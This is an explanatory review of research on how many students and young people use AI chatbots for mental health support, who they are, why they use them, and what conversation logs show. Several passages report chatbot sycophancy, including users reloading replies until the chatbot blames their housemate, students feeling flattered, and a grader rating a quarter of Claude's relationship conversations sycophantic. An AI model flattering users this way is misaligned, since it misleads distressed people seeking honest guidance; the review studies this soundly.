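Bodner and colleagues combined published figures from 19 records and estimated that about 27% of AI users had used AI for mental health support. A simple average, which counts every survey equally, was 30%. They found the records by searching Google, Google Scholar and PubMed in August 2025 and again in April 2026.

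Besides combining different definitions, the 27% average mixes surveys of AI users with surveys that include non-users, even though it is labelled a share of AI users. For example, it includes 49% from one American study, which is a share of people who use language models, and RAND's 13.1%, which is a share of all young people.

Some of the inputs are also doubtful. The largest survey, by SurveyMonkey, had 25,030 American adults. The review's table lists its results as 23% for millennials and 8% for baby boomers, but the calculation uses 23% for the whole survey. The 21% average for young people appears to combine four surveys, including a poll by the security company Norton in which 36% of parents said their child used AI for emotional support or companionship. Without that figure, the average would be 16%. The 12.3% average for university students seems to be based on 176 nursing students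 in Jordan and 428 students in the United States, whose data are from 2024.

More data of the same kind would not do much to resolve the disagreement. The review's average was 37% for surveys with up to 1,500 respondents, 23% for larger ones with up to 5,000, and 38% for the largest. If the disagreement were mainly due to chance, the bigger surveys would give similar results, but Kantar's online poll of over 10,000 people gave 54% and a survey of 4,666 Canadian adults gave 10%.

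Even the range of 3% to 70% that opens the review compares unlike things. The 3% matches the share of conversations that were emotional (2.9%) in an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. If three of a student's 100 conversations with Claude in a term were about her distress, a survey would count her as a user, but those conversations would add little to Anthropic's percentage. For the 70%, the review cites a Common Sense Media report on AI companions, but the review's own table lists a figure of only 12% from that report for emotional or mental health support.

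### A rough figure for university students

Estimates for people of university age differ less than the headlines suggest. RAND's two surveys found 22.2% and 24.1% among Americans aged 18 to 21, including non-students. The figure was 18% at the two American institutions, 25.1% at Bath, and 18% or 33% in Cibyl's research, depending on the question. The 40% among applied psychology students is probably atypical. Between a sixth and a third of students have probably used a chatbot for some kind of mental health support, and the true figure is more likely to be near a quarter than at either end of that range.

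Far fewer seek mental health advice from chatbots regularly. If the 18- to 21-year-old users in RAND's second survey did so as often as the other users, about 10% of that age group sought such advice at least once a month.

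## Who uses chatbots for support, and what other help they get

Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for support vary, but surveys fairly consistently find that distressed people are more likely to do so. Times Higher Education reported the same of the Bath students with the lowest wellbeing. The reasons are much less clear, as is whether the chatbot replaces a friend or counsellor.

### Pupils in England

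The Oxford survey that put use at only 2.7% is the most informative about users, because a very large number of pupils answered questions about many other parts of their lives. Okechukwu and colleagues used the 2025 round of OxWell, a repeated survey that pupils fill in during the school day, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. They put ten characteristics into one statistical model, so each adjusted odds ratio below compares pupils who are alike on the other nine. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

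| Characteristic | Adjusted odds ratio for using AI for support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 3.27 | 2.64–4.04 |
| "Other" ethnic group | 3.27 | 2.44–4.33 |
| Trans or gender diverse | 2.24 | 1.61–3.09 |
| Often experiences food insecurity | 1.87 | 1.18–2.85 |
| Often lonely | 1.58 | 1.20–2.10 |
| Bullied two or three times a month | 1.57 | 1.05–2.28 |
| Each standard deviation more depression and anxiety symptoms | 1.46 | 1.32–1.62 |
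| Has ever self-harmed | 1.39 | 1.09–1.78 |

So few pupils used AI for support that these odds ratios are nearly the same as ratios of rates. In this kind of model, they can also be multiplied together. A pupil who is often lonely, has self-harmed and scores one standard deviation above average for depression and anxiety has about 3.2 times the odds of an otherwise similar pupil with none of these problems (1.58 × 1.39 × 1.46). If 2% of pupils without these problems used AI for support, about 6% of pupils with all three would. That is a clear difference, but more than nine in ten pupils with all three problems would still report no such use.

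Being Asian multiplied the odds by as much as those three problems together. Mass General Brigham also reports higher odds for Asian students, about double, at two American institutions. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an online survey of American adults aged 18 to 49, Black respondents had about twice the odds of white ones. The paper suggests that stigma, poor access to care and mistrust of services may make software more attractive to some minorities. The English data are loosely consistent with this, since Asian pupils who used AI were more likely than other users to find it helpful (adjusted odds ratio 2.14) and to want further support (1.80). But nobody asked the pupils whether stigma or mistrust had put them off other help.

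Okechukwu and colleagues also included neurodivergence in the model but do not list it among the significant predictors. This is slightly at odds with the higher use among disabled students at Bath, although the two categories only partly overlap.

Of the 580 pupils in England who rated the support they got from chatbots, 55.9% called it helpful, 31.4% neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 12.8% unhelpful. In RAND's surveys, more than 90% of users called the advice at least somewhat helpful, but those questionnaires had no neutral option.

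Most users (63.2%) said they would have liked additional support from at least one source on a list. Wanting this was more common among users who were often lonely (adjusted odds ratio 2.06) or had self-harmed (2.12). The analysis covered only AI users, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot leaves pupils wanting more help than a school counsellor would.

### American students and Ontario pupils

The American students took part in the 2024–25 Healthy Minds Study, a yearly web survey of college students' mental health. Cindy Liu and her colleagues analysed answers from 675 of them and found that 18% had used AI for mental health. Students with moderate depression, severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidality were roughly twice as likely to have done so. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only about 120 users, from an art and design school and a large public university.

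Students who used AI for other things, such as schoolwork or planning a trip, were also more likely to ask it about mental health, according to Fordham University, where one of Liu's co-authors works. This other use was one of the strongest predictors, so a comparison of users with non-users is partly a comparison of people who use AI a lot with people who don't.

The study that Gawel describes partly avoids this problem because it covered only adults who already used generative AI. Almost half of those with severe psychological distress had used it for mental health support, compared with nearly a third overall. Distress therefore seems to matter even among people who already use the software.

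The University of Ottawa ran the largest survey, of 39,761 pupils in Ontario. The researchers measured emotional problems using scales from the Ontario Child Health Study and a validated clinical threshold, according to Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids*. Among pupils who had gone to AI about their feelings or relationships, 57.7% scored above the threshold, compared with 29.2% of the rest.

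Those percentages also imply that about 35% of the pupils with serious emotional problems had used AI in this way, against about 14% of the others. A teacher who learns that a pupil confides in a chatbot therefore has good reason to ask how she is, as the Ottawa researchers recommend. But looking only for chatbot users would miss about two-thirds of the pupils with serious problems.

### Three explanations for the link

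*Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (Langreo, 2026), an Education Week interview, reports that some student uses of AI are associated with worse mental health. Such an association has at least three explanations, which can all be partly true.

Suppose a student, Dina, talks to a chatbot every Sunday and is more anxious than most people on her course. She may have started because she was anxious. The conversations may also have made her more anxious, perhaps because she goes over the same worries each week or because they replaced time she used to spend with friends. Or she may have moved to a city where she knows nobody, and loneliness both made her anxious and led her to use the chatbot.

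Each explanation has consequences that could, in principle, be checked:

| Explanation | What happens over time | What happens if Dina stops using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Distress leads to use | Her anxiety rises before she starts | Little change, unless the chatbot was helping |
| Use worsens distress | Her anxiety rises after she starts, more than in similar students who don't | She gets better |
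| Loneliness or lack of care drives both | Use and anxiety both rise after she becomes isolated or loses her care | Little change until she has company or treatment |

Researchers can still use a one-off survey to test whether a particular third factor accounts for the link. If loneliness fully explained it, equally lonely pupils would be equally distressed whether or not they used a chatbot. In Ontario, emotional problems were 98% more common among chatbot users before any adjustment. After the researchers allowed for demographics, loneliness, pupils' sense of mattering to others and their use of AI for schoolwork, the gap fell by nearly three-quarters, to 26%.

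The drop from 98% to 26% after adjusting for loneliness and similar factors could occur whether loneliness leads pupils to use chatbots or chatbots make pupils lonelier. If chatbots make pupils lonelier, and that loneliness makes them depressed, the adjustment removes some of the chatbots' harm from the estimate. The drop therefore doesn't establish that loneliness and similar factors cause most of the link.

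In the English survey, symptoms of depression and anxiety still predicted use after Okechukwu and colleagues adjusted for loneliness, bullying, food insecurity, and parents' mental health and substance use. Among American adults, having no close friend to confide in was not associated with more AI use. If anything, those without one used it slightly less (adjusted odds ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.59 to 1.07).

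Hardship may matter more for heavy use than for whether people use AI at all. YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports on a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health. The company classed 9% of the young people who used AI as "emotionally entangled superusers". Those who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be in this group, and young people with little family support or with money problems were also more likely to rely on AI emotionally. In the American adult survey, people with suicidal thoughts were no more likely than others to use AI for their mental health, but they had 2.4 times the odds of using it heavily. Studies that treat all users as one group will obscure this difference.

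Most users have had some contact with services, so lack of care explains chatbot use less well than it might seem. Nearly half of the English users had received help from health or social services within the year, and American adults in counselling used AI more than those who had never had counselling. Users may still get too little care for their needs, since 63.2% wanted more.

A general effect of using AI also seems unlikely, though the evidence is mixed. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used a large online survey, with 20,847 participants according to Particle News' *Study Links Frequent Personal Use of AI Chatbots to Higher Self-Reported Depression*. More frequent personal use was associated with stronger depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. In Ontario, however, heavier use for schoolwork was associated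 with somewhat more emotional problems.

The Ontario figures also give a rough upper limit on the harm chatbots could be doing. About 35% of all the pupils were above the threshold for serious emotional problems. If chatbots had caused all of the unadjusted gap, the share without them would be 29%, six points lower. If they had caused only the part that remained after adjustment, it would be about 2.5 points lower. Either would be a lot of children, but most of the distress in these schools must have other causes.

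### What happens when researchers follow people over time

Longitudinal studies question the same people repeatedly, so they can show whether changes in chatbot use come before or after changes in mood. Of three recent studies on this question, two followed adults who used chatbots socially, which is quite different from a student asking ChatGPT about exam nerves.

Folk and Dunn studied more than 2,000 adults for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia answered four surveys over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader scale of social connection,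 people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

A small effect of chatbots could show up on a single question but not on a broad scale, because one answer can reflect a bad week while scores on a broad scale change slowly. The result could also be a fluke of the less reliable measure. Folk and Dunn think loneliness may draw people to chatbots, which may then make them lonelier, but they stress that the analysis was exploratory.

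In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start did not have significantly lower wellbeing at the end, once the researchers had allowed for their earlier wellbeing and their later use. The direct association was −0.03 standard deviations and could easily have been chance. There was also an indirect association of about the same size, because intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and those who used it intensively at the end had lower wellbeing. A drop of 0.03 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th.

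Zhang and colleagues traced most of this to time with other people. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But although the study followed participants for a year, they reported their chatbot use, social time and wellbeing in the same second questionnaire. Someone who became depressed during the year, stopped seeing friends and started talking to a character instead could have given the same answers. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that a statistical pathway between things measured together doesn't show which happened first.

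The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive chatbot use than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for differences between the two groups, but only those they had measured.

The study closest to this subject is Hu's *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (2026), which surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by AI chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, after accounting for their earlier loneliness. But feeling supported was also indirectly linked to more loneliness, because these students became more anxious about social situations and that anxiety predicted later loneliness.

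Hu measured how supported students felt, not how much they used a chatbot. A student who used one every night but found it useless would get a low score, so the result applies more to satisfied users than to frequent ones.

These studies give some support to the vicious circle that Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes, in which isolated people turn to AI companions and then see other people even less. But the effects are small and not very consistent. Among ordinary student users, distress and chatbot use are probably linked mainly because distressed students turn to chatbots. Many users ask for advice only now and then, and a student who has asked ChatGPT about stress twice in a year is unlikely to have become depressed because of it. This doesn't rule out harm to the few who talk to a chatbot for hours.

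### Data that could separate the explanations

Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports a researcher's call for studies that follow young people over time and combine records of their behaviour with what they say about themselves. A study of university students might recruit first-years in September, before most of them have confided in a chatbot, and ask them every week about their mood and social contact. Yearly surveys would be too far apart to track changes such as a student starting to use a chatbot three days after a break-up. With the students' permission, researchers could also collect the dates and lengths of their chatbot conversations, since few people can remember how often they did something last month.

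Even weekly data would leave room for hidden causes, and the best way to deal with those is to compare students whom chance has put in different situations. Counselling queues may allow this. If two students have equally severe problems but one waits two weeks and the other six because of when they happened to sign up, a difference in their chatbot use would show the effect of lacking care. Researchers can also assign chatbot use at random. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did this and found no significant effect on loneliness or relationships compared with a control group.

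### Do chatbots replace people?

Liu worries that unregulated tools "could stand in for human support", but the English results look reassuring. Of the 662 pupils who had used AI for support, 610 (92.1%) had also used some other kind of support in the past year. Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that AI supplements other help and does not usually replace it.

The 92.1% includes pupils whose only other source was online, such as a website. A better figure for human help is 83.5%, the share who had been supported by friends or family, by someone at school or in the community, or by health or social services. But a pupil who saw a school counsellor in the autumn and relied on ChatGPT after Christmas would count as having used both, even if ChatGPT had replaced the counsellor. The survey's framing may also have raised the figure, since pupils who think of themselves as having sought support are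 likely to tick several sources.

McBain and colleagues found a similar pattern in RAND's second survey. Young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for advice. But most of the chatbot users RAND surveyed had told nobody that they used one, so a young person's doctor may not know about it.

The best evidence for AI replacing professional care comes from the American adult survey. It asked 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether they had seen one more or less often since they started using AI for the same purpose.

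| Group of AI users | Number | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currently in counselling | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| In counselling only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Everyone who had ever seen a professional | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |

The claim that one in four users cut back on human help comes from the 28.4% who reported fewer visits. But 118 of those 145 people were no longer in counselling when they answered. Someone who finished therapy in the spring and started using ChatGPT in the summer would also report fewer visits, even though the chatbot had nothing to do with it. Among those still in counselling, more people said their visits to a professional had increased than decreased. However, this comparison may understate how many people cut back, because it leaves out anyone who quit therapy in favour of a chatbot.

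The results are more worrying for heavy users, defined as people who used AI for their mental health every day, or on several days a week for a substantial time. Half of them (42 of 83) said they now saw professionals less often, compared with 24% of lighter users. As a group, heavy users also rated AI about as highly as human counselling, while everyone else clearly preferred people. The group was small and the researchers did not record why people cut back, so we cannot tell how many gave up a therapist for a chatbot and how many turned to a chatbot when therapy ended or became too expensive.

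In the survey, about 43% of people currently in counselling used AI for their mental health at least weekly, compared with 39% of those who had counselling in the past and 24% of those who had never had any. This comparison doesn't rely on anyone's memory of past visits, and it suggests that therapy and chatbots attract many of the same people. The question about visits could not identify people who never book a first appointment because of the chatbot. This may be the most important kind of replacement for students, because many of them are having their first serious difficulties.

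How much support students get from people may also affect whether a chatbot adds to that support or substitutes for it. In a separate survey, 92 Fordham undergraduates rated AI below family, friends and professionals as a source of support, but those with less supportive families rated it more highly. In Hu's study, feeling supported by AI predicted less loneliness later among students who already had strong support from people, but did not significantly predict it among those with little. The studies were in different countries and measured different things, but together they suggest that students with less human support may value chatbots more and benefit from them less.

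Cibyl's respondents named friends and family less often in 2026 than in 2021, but the sample changed too much for the decline to show that chatbots replaced them.

AI rarely seems to replace all other support, at least among school pupils. Only 52 of the 24,132 pupils in the English analysis had used AI and nothing else, or about two in a school of 1,000. Another 57 or so had combined it only with other online sources. Okechukwu and colleagues think these pupils may be harder for services to identify, since nobody at home, at school or in a clinic has been helping them.

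## What students say about why they do it

Students who use chatbots for mental health support most often say they do so because a chatbot is always available. This finding comes from *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, the Belgian survey behind the 40% figure for applied psychology students. In the winter of 2025–26, the 73 users among its 181 students picked their reasons from a list and could add others. Two researchers sorted the added reasons into topics. The survey also included 276 mostly older users from the general public, recruited through open calls for people who used chatbots this way.

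| Reason for using a chatbot | Students | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | 63.0% | 70.3% |
| Easier than talking to a real person | 46.6% | 38.0% |
| Anonymous | 32.9% | 25.7% |
| Uses chatbots for everything anyway | 28.8% | 38.4% |
| Gives good support | 24.7% | 51.8% |
| Free, or cheaper than professional help | 19.2% | 33.0% |
| Likes talking to chatbots | 12.3% | 15.9% |
| Somebody recommended it | 4.1% | 2.9% |

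Students were half as likely as the public to say that chatbots gave good support. They also used chatbots less often. More than two-thirds used them rarely, and none used them daily. The open calls probably attracted enthusiasts from the public, so students may differ less from ordinary adult users.

### Whom the researchers asked

*Understanding University Students' Experiences of Engaging With AI and Apps* (Groot, Ainsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 21 Bath students, averaging half an hour, in April and May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. Groot labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels into themes and revised the themes with colleagues. Researchers who use this method, reflexive thematic analysis, accept that their own outlook shapes the result. The team excluded anyone who was in treatment or scored above a cut-off for depression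 or anxiety. Some participants had never used a wellbeing app, so part of what they said was hypothetical, and they often talked about apps and AI as if they were the same thing.

The University of Warwick's *Exploring university students' experience of using conversational AI for mental health purposes* describes hour-long interviews with 16 students who had used AI for their mental health and were moderately or very lonely. They wanted emotional validation, listening without judgement, practical advice, companionship and support when they felt lonely. The team is still drafting its article, and its summary does not rank these motives. The team had planned 20 interviews but struggled to find enough students who met both conditions.

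Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, collected shorter answers from more people. In April 2024 they asked 270 adults in 29 countries, about 44% of them students, to write about a time they had turned to ChatGPT for support. Three supervised trainee counselling psychologists sorted the answers into themes. The researchers had screened out anyone who had used ChatGPT this way only once or twice, so the sample leaves out people who tried it and soon gave up.

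In *ChatGPT for mental health support*, Daswani, Koo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 392 students at the University of British Columbia. Most questions had fixed lists of answers, and the researchers looked for themes in the responses to the few open ones. About two-thirds of the students (259) had used ChatGPT for their mental health. That is far above most estimates, but the survey was open only to people who used AI at least monthly, and its definition of support included managing stress and self-care.

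Interviews and written answers are good evidence of people's motives, what they tried first and what the chatbot means to them. A survey that only counts users doesn't collect this information. Several Bath students said they would go for a run or talk to friends first and would try an app only if that failed. One of them, Brenda, expected to stop once she felt better, so giving up a chatbot can be a sign of recovery.

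The number of interviewees who mention a reason is a poor guide to how common that reason is among students. Interviews also can't establish that chatbots help, because a student who feels calmer after a chat doesn't know how she would have felt without it. Only one of Luo's participants rated ChatGPT as not helpful at all, which is unsurprising among people who had kept using it.

### Cost, waiting and the middle of the night

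People who turn to a chatbot because therapy costs too much or the wait is too long would presumably have preferred a professional. One participant in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts or other mental health concerns, started using a chatbot because "I couldn't afford therapy and needed somewhere to talk". British students can usually see a university counsellor for free, so waiting is probably a bigger reason for them than cost. The Canadian survey can't show how much cost matters because its list of possible benefits didn't include low cost.

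Shorter waiting lists would do less to help a student who wants to talk at 2am, when the counselling service is closed and her friends are asleep. It can also be hard to confide in friends when the problem involves them. Molly, one of the Bath students, normally confided in her friends but thought an app would be useful if something went wrong within the group.

### Shame and the fear of being a burden

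Many students have people they could talk to but don't want to trouble them. Robert, at Bath, liked that with an app "you don't feel like you're sort of wasting a GP's time." A 29-year-old woman in Luo's study went to ChatGPT after a break-up because "I didn't want to bother my friends anymore." In Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026), based on interviews with young people, a young woman said "you don't want to trauma dump all over your friends." A student quoted in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* valued being able to raise even a trivial problem without bothering anyone.

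These students don't want to take up other people's time or try their patience. Telling them that services exist may not change much, since Robert already knew he could see a GP. Persuading them that their problem is worth somebody's time might help more.

Some students also turn to chatbots because they fear being judged, by professionals as well as friends. Hayley, another Bath student, had held back when she started therapy because she wondered what her therapist would think of her. With an app, she said, "you can be as blunt and honest as you want". In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven undergraduates with different attachment styles, meaning their habitual ways of relating to people close to them. Students across those styles valued ChatGPT as a place to talk about feelings with little risk. Some of the young people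 Hopelab interviewed feared that a person might later use their secrets against them.

Mental health apps can carry a stigma of their own. Ralph, at Bath, imagined somebody picking up his phone, seeing a mental health app and concluding that something was wrong with him. Elsa thought there might be more stigma in using the university's own app than a commercial one. This may be one reason students prefer ChatGPT to purpose-built chatbots. Most of them already have it for coursework, so having it on their phone doesn't suggest a mental health problem.

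### Control, advice and being remembered

A chatbot also lets the user control the conversation. One woman in Luo's study liked that she "could simply tell it how [she] wanted to proceed". *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that users steer the chatbot with instructions and reload its replies until they get one that suits them. They wanted support without risking rejection or having to look after another person's feelings.

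This control probably makes it easier to start talking about something painful. But it also increases the risk of sycophancy. A student who is furious with his housemate can reload the answer until he gets one that blames the housemate, which would be difficult with a friend.

Much of what students want is practical. The most common topics among the Belgian students were personal concerns (76.8%) and situations in their social lives (57.6%). Luo's participants asked how to calm down, whether they were overreacting, how to make a hard decision and where to find treatment for depression. Cibyl's respondents most often wrote about getting clarity or working out what to do next. Students who use chatbots this way may not think of them as confidants.

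Others value a chatbot that remembers what they have told it. Students who tried a coaching chatbot for *GROW* (2026) liked it best when it followed up on earlier conversations. "It remembered that I had midterms and asked how I'm coping," one said. A participant in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* who had become attached to a chatbot said that "sometimes it forgets what I've told it and I end up feeling worse".

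People can want a chatbot to remember them but still find its memory unsettling. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) compared a switch for the chatbot's memory with an option to delete conversations. Participants expected the chatbot to be about equally helpful with either control, but with the memory switch they felt less protected and were less willing to use the chatbot.

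### Why students refuse or give up

The 133 students in British Columbia who had never used ChatGPT for their mental health most often cited privacy, inaccurate answers and the lack of human empathy as reasons. They all used AI regularly for other things, so they were not avoiding it out of unfamiliarity.

Students' privacy worries are often about people they know. In *Future Me, a Prospection-Based Chatbot to Promote Mental Well-Being in Youth*, several participants feared that university staff might read their conversations and that this could affect their studies or careers. Some students who would confide in a commercial chatbot may therefore avoid one offered by their university, even if it protects their data better. Some students in *GROW* also limited what they told the chatbot because of privacy, although many felt comfortable sharing very personal things.

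**Generic replies.** A 22-year-old woman in Luo's study asked ChatGPT to play a therapist but found that "the answers were really general and obvious". Students in *GROW* called repetitive replies "robotic" and "shallow". Some of these complaints are really about safety measures. One man commented, "Not helpful at all, only told me to visit a doctor." Luo and colleagues think users see coldness when ChatGPT is following rules that make it recommend professional help. A referral can be the right answer and still drive somebody away, especially if it is all the chatbot offers. These comments date from early 2024, and current models write much less stilted replies.

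Only three of the 73 Belgian students reported a bad experience, mainly feeling misunderstood or flattered. This is weak evidence that flattery is rare, because students can only report flattery they notice, and a chatbot that wrongly takes their side may seem supportive. Some of Luo's participants, however, thought the chatbot's sympathy was fake, which made them feel more alone.

Bath students doubted that software could understand a particular person's situation. Harry got frustrated with AI because "there are certain things that they don't really understand". Molly trusted professionals more because they were trained and would know what to do. Others wanted a chatbot to detect when a problem was beyond its abilities and put the user in touch with a person.

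Some students wanted human support. Ellie, also at Bath, said, "Sometimes you just sort of need a person?" Henry pointed out that a GP can see a patient's face and notice when the conversation hasn't got to the bottom of how the patient feels. Meghan did not think an app would be good enough in a crisis.

Meghan and the others were well when they said this, and people in a crisis may act differently. A 22-year-old woman in Luo's study wrote that she used ChatGPT when she felt depressed or suicidal, because she couldn't talk to anyone in her life without worrying them. Students may be most afraid of being a burden when their problem is most serious, which is also when most students think human support is essential.

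Using a chatbot can also bring a new kind of shame. "I felt like a loser," wrote a 23-year-old woman, who felt empty after confiding in something that wasn't even sentient. Such shame may help explain why students who find chatbots useful don't always recommend them. In the Belgian survey, 53% of the students called their conversations helpful, but only 18% would recommend using a chatbot for mental health and 40% would not. These students were future psychologists, so they may have more faith in professionals than most students do.

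### An addition to therapy or a replacement for it

According to the Health Belief Model, people decide whether to try something that might improve their health by weighing the benefits they expect against the barriers they see, such as cost, embarrassment or doubts about whether it works.

Park, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, applied the model to both AI and therapists. In April and May 2025, 1,155 students at an American university and 651 adults from an online panel rated AI and therapists on the same 12 benefits and barriers. They rated how strongly they intended to use each regularly for their mental health, from 0 to 100. The researchers then looked for the beliefs that most consistently predicted those intentions.

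Students who thought AI could offer emotional support, help with relationships and personalised answers were more likely to intend to use it. Students who rated any one of these beliefs a standard deviation higher had an intention score about 5 points higher. Doubt about AI's reliability was associated with a score lower by about the same amount. Privacy worries did not consistently predict a lower intention, though students who had them were keener on therapists.

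Easy access did not consistently predict students' intentions either, although it was the most popular reason in the Belgian survey. These results can both be right if nearly all students agree that a chatbot is always available. That belief then wouldn't predict which students want to use one, even if it is a real reason for those who do.

Park and colleagues conclude that students treated AI as a complement to therapy, using each to fill gaps left by the other, while the adults more often treated it as a substitute. The clearest evidence is that, when asked about the roles AI plays in mental health support, 9.7% of students chose "therapist substitute", compared with 29.8% of the adults. The students also had less intention of using AI for their mental health.

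The other results fit this conclusion less well. Students who rated therapists' emotional support highly were slightly less inclined to use AI, and those who doubted therapists' reliability were more inclined to use it, as would be expected if they saw the two as alternatives. The researchers suggest that students can combine the two because they have campus counselling, while adults face greater financial barriers. But the students rated therapists as less affordable than the adults did. The adults were also 25 years older on average, so the difference may have more to do with age than with access to care. Students may plausibly use AI alongside therapy, and the English pupils' answers also support this, but this study is only modest evidence for it.

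Students who use both a chatbot and a therapist often don't tell the therapist. Of the 73 Belgian students, 42 were in therapy or had been in the past, and 35 of those (83.3%) had not told their therapist about the chatbot. Half of the 42 had already finished therapy, and some of them may have started using a chatbot only afterwards. But at least 14 of the 21 students still in therapy had not told their therapist, even if none of the 21 former patients had.

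## What records of real conversations show

Students' answers to surveys about using chatbots for mental health support depend on what they remember and what they think counts as support. Records of conversations avoid both problems because researchers can count what people typed. Two such counts suggest that mental health conversations are a small part of chatbot use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of sampled conversations with Claude sought personal guidance of any kind, including advice on careers and money. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, found that 0.21% or 4.90% of a large set of ChatGPT conversations concerned mental health, depending on the definition.

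### A strict definition and a broad one

Ryan McBain, who also led RAND's surveys of young people, published the ChatGPT study with his colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026. They analysed 620,699 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to have recorded in return for free access to ChatGPT. The abstract describes a study of adolescents, but the methods include no step for identifying them, and WildChat holds only limited information about its users. The results therefore apply to users of any age.

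The researchers had a language model score every conversation from 0 (absent) to 2 (central) on how central mental health was, how much the user was seeking help, how much clinical language appeared, and how severe the distress was. They then counted conversations in two ways.

| Definition | What a conversation needed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | A score of at least 1 for mental health as a topic | 30,394 | 4.90% |
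| Strict | An identifiable real person taking part, who explicitly sought help with a psychological problem | 1,317 | 0.21% |

The broad count is 23 times the strict one. The broad definition would include a student who wants an outline for an essay on the causes of depression, or someone writing a story about a character with panic attacks, though neither is looking for support. The strict definition probably leaves out people who are, such as Callum, who vents about his housemate at 2am but doesn't ask for help.

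The choice of definition could have legal consequences. A law requiring companies to take special care in "mental health conversations" would cover about one WildChat conversation in 20 under the broad definition and one in 471 under the strict one. McBain and colleagues recommend reporting crises, clinical questions, and everyday emotional or relationship talk separately. A crisis requires reliable detection and a route to help, while a clinical question requires accuracy and a suitable referral. With everyday emotional talk, they are more concerned about dependence on the chatbot.

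### How accurate the count is

To check the model, two of the researchers separately labelled 370 conversations as related to mental health or not. They agreed on 94%, and a third researcher settled the other 22. Most of the conversations plainly had nothing to do with mental health, so high agreement was likely even by chance. The two researchers scored 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

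The published accuracy figures imply roughly these counts:

| | Model said yes | Model said no |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers said yes (about 39) | 34 | 5 |
| Researchers said no (about 331) | 17 | 314 |

The model found 87% of the relevant conversations, but a third of the conversations it flagged were false alarms. This is a serious problem for the broad count of 30,394. The model wrongly flagged about 5% of the unrelated conversations in the check, and at that rate it would flag about 31,000 of the 620,699 conversations even if none concerned mental health.

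The true broad share could therefore be well below 4.90%. It is hard to say how far below, because the researchers judged about 10% of the 370 conversations in the check to be related to mental health, twice the broad share. They may have used a looser standard when labelling by hand, or the sample may have contained unusually many such conversations. The paper's confidence interval of 4.84% to 4.95% accounts only for sampling error, not for labelling errors. The paper also reports no separate check of the strict definition.

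### Emotional conversations with Claude

For its 2026 study, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated grader then picked out 37,657 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. "Should I drop out of my course?" would count, but a general question about what causes panic attacks would not.

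Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%. Health and relationships, the topics closest to mental health support, together account for about 2.3% of all the conversations, and that figure includes questions about physical health. The grader judged a quarter of the relationship conversations sycophantic, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall.

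Some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, as people have also said in interviews. In the study, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. This is a minimum, because people have little reason to tell a chatbot where else they get help. The share was far higher among the English pupils asked directly in the Oxford survey.

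Anthropic's earlier study, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), looked more directly at emotional use. It found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were "affective", meaning that people talked to Claude personally because of an emotional or psychological need. The category covered relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. The researchers first removed requests for stories and other written content, so the student with the fictional panic attacks would not have been counted.

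The difference between 2.9% and 6% is not evidence of growth, because the later study counted requests for guidance about money and work even when they involved no emotional need. It also left out conversations in which a lonely user wanted company but not advice.

The labels in the 2025 study can be misleading. Some conversations labelled "counselling" involved drafting clinical documents and assessment materials, probably for mental health professionals. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. But people who came for counselling or coaching occasionally drifted into companionship during long exchanges, so a label based on how a conversation began might not describe how it ended.

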